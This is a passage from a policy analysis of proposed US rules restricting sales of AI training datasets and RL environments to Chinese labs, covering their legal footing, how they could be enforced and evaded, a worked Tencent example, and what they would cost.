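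A statute covering RL environments would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. The vendors' speech is commercial and technical, and Dagher's exemption for public datasets would help the government show that it wasn't suppressing ideas. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court was also willing to defer to Congress about the risk from a Chinese company. A ban on Americans writing tax explanations for any Chinese lab would be much more vulnerable, because the government would have to explain why material that is harmless in a textbook is dangerous in a training set.

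The narrow rule singles out speech by subject, which usually makes courts more suspicious, but the government can point to cyberattacks and epidemics as the harm it wants to prevent. McCaul's condition is legally safer if it addresses a conflict of interest in the government work itself, because the Supreme Court has held that the government can't use its money to control what recipients say outside the programme it is paying for.

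### Checking the buyers

Dagher expects enforcement to be manageable because data vendors have a handful of well-known customers. This is convincing for custom work, which takes weeks of meetings with the buyer's researchers. A front company would have to explain what the model gets wrong, test each batch of data and send back corrections, all while hiding who owned the model.

Once a vendor sends a finished dataset, the buyer can copy it to Beijing in minutes without leaving any trace that the vendor can see. Chips are easier to check because inspectors can visit a warehouse and count machines. A vendor could slightly change details such as invoice numbers in each customer's copy, so that a leaked file would identify the customer that leaked it, but somebody would first have to find the leaked file.

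Chinese labs have some experience hiding their identities. The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigators found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. Faking a company that can negotiate a $400,000 purchase is harder than faking a chatbot account, but a middleman could buy the data through a real company.

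Most foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies don't need to hide their ownership. Reports in 2026 described OpenAI and Google serving Singapore units of listed Chinese firms. A seller can usually trace such a unit to its parent in a few minutes, so enforcement depends on whether the rules require that check and on the consequences of skipping it. A data vendor has less excuse for not checking than OpenAI or Google, which have to screen millions of accounts.

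Chip controls show that a rule on subsidiaries can fail even when it is clear. BIS's May 2026 guidance on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries only restated an existing requirement. In *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), FDD, a Washington think tank that favours tougher controls, infers from the guidance, rather than from sales figures, that American firms may have sold high-end chips to Chinese subsidiaries for more than a year.

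Middlemen could also make a restriction hard to enforce. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The November chip rule requires overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users. A data vendor could identify its end users only by keeping an environment on its own servers, where it can see who connects. That would be expensive, and it wouldn't work for written datasets, which labs have to download to use.

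Diplomacy could weaken any of these rules. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones, then in November suspended the change for a year as part of a trade truce with China. Tang notes that the latest chip rule came out on the day President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. An administration could also bargain away a restriction on data, unless Congress had written it into law.

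### Rewards for whistleblowers

Unlike a Commerce licence, Dagher's proposal could be enforced with the help of whistleblower rewards. Under an existing law, people who report IEEPA violations receive 10% to 30% of the penalties, from a pool of $300 million. Dagher thinks the rewards would be especially effective in an industry where a few firms each employ tens of thousands of contractors.

Most contractors would have little to report because they often don't know which lab will use their work. Sales staff and engineers are more likely to know, but there are far fewer of them. A vendor's rivals might also know something, judging by how readily two of them criticised Mercor.

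The law also pays informants only when penalties exceed $1 million. A single illegal sale of $400,000 could bring a civil penalty of up to $800,000, too little for a reward. Five such sales could bring penalties of up to $4 million and earn an informant between $400,000 and $1.2 million. The rewards would therefore work best against vendors that sell regularly to Chinese labs, which are also the vendors that matter most.

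### An accounting dataset sold in Singapore

Suppose an American vendor has a finished dataset of 500 accounting tasks. Each task has an invented company's invoices and ledgers, a question, an accountant's answer and a rubric. The vendor has already sold copies to two American labs and now sells a third for $400,000 to a Singapore company that Tencent wholly owns. Tencent is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies but not on the Entity List. Under current law, the vendor can probably make the sale without government approval, since the files contain no real people's data.

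Dagher's rule would cover the buyer, since Tencent would surely be among the listed developers and its Singapore company would count too if the rule copied the 50% ownership test. But the vendor made nothing to Tencent's specification, so the sale would fall outside the rule as he describes it. If the Justice Department extended the rule to finished datasets, the vendor would invoke the Berman Amendment, and its case would be strong for the accountants' answers but weaker for the ledgers. The rule would apply without much doubt if Tencent asked for 100 of the tasks in Chinese accounting format.

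The effect of a Commerce licence requirement would depend on what was in the package. If the dataset came with working accounting software and a grading program, BIS could require a licence for the shipment to Singapore based on where the parent company is headquartered, as it does with chips. Tencent's Singapore company would need another licence to send the files to Shenzhen. The vendor could avoid the requirement by removing the software and selling only the documents, questions, answers and rubrics. Tencent has plenty of engineers who could build the missing programs, so the requirement would add some weeks of work.

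The contracting condition would give a vendor with Army work a reason to turn the sale down, if it covered subsidiaries of listed companies. A vendor without federal contracts would still make the sale, and Tencent would only need one such vendor with a decent accounting dataset.

The narrow rule would let the sale through, because bookkeeping is neither cybersecurity nor biology.

None of the four, as their supporters have described them, would reliably stop this sale. Congress could stop it with a statute that named finished datasets, covered majority-owned subsidiaries and forbade resale to Chinese developers. The vendor would then refuse Tencent's Singapore company. It might still sell to an independent Singapore startup that promised not to pass the files on, and would have little way of knowing if the startup broke that promise.

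### What the rules would cost

Lost sales would hurt AfterQuery far more than Mercor, while customer checks would be hardest on the smallest vendors. A compliance officer would cost $200,000 a year, which is 10% of the revenue of a startup that earns $2 million but only 0.01% of Mercor's at its June rate. Some small vendors would probably avoid the expense by refusing all customers in places like Singapore, including companies with no connection to China.

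A restriction would also deprive Washington of a source of information. American vendors can now learn from custom orders where Chinese models are weak. Requiring vendors to report these orders to the government would preserve that knowledge, but Chinese customers would leave once they heard about the requirement.

Contractors would lose work mainly on custom orders. If Chinese labs stopped buying $200 million of custom data a year, and vendors paid two thirds of their revenue to contractors, as Mercor does, contractors would lose about $133 million a year. They would lose less from finished datasets, because vendors pay them before selling the data.

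A Commerce licence could have a worse side effect, on hiring. Under export rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a Chinese citizen in the United States generally counts as exporting it to China, unless that person has permanent residence. If BIS controlled RL environments, a vendor might need a licence before a Chinese graduate student in Boston could work on the code, and many vendors would find it simpler not to hire the student.

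The exemptions for public material would mostly protect open-source developers once they had published their work, but might not cover work in progress. Two researchers in Seattle and Hangzhou who were building an environment together might need a licence to exchange drafts, even if they planned to publish the result a month later. A rule could exempt material that its makers intend to publish, but a vendor could then claim that intention for anything.

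Dagher's exemption also doesn't settle whether Alibaba could pay an American vendor $1 million to build an environment and release it to the public. The finished environment would be exempt, but building it to Alibaba's specifications looks like the service he wants to ban. If the rule allowed this, Alibaba would be paying for data that American open-source labs could use for free.
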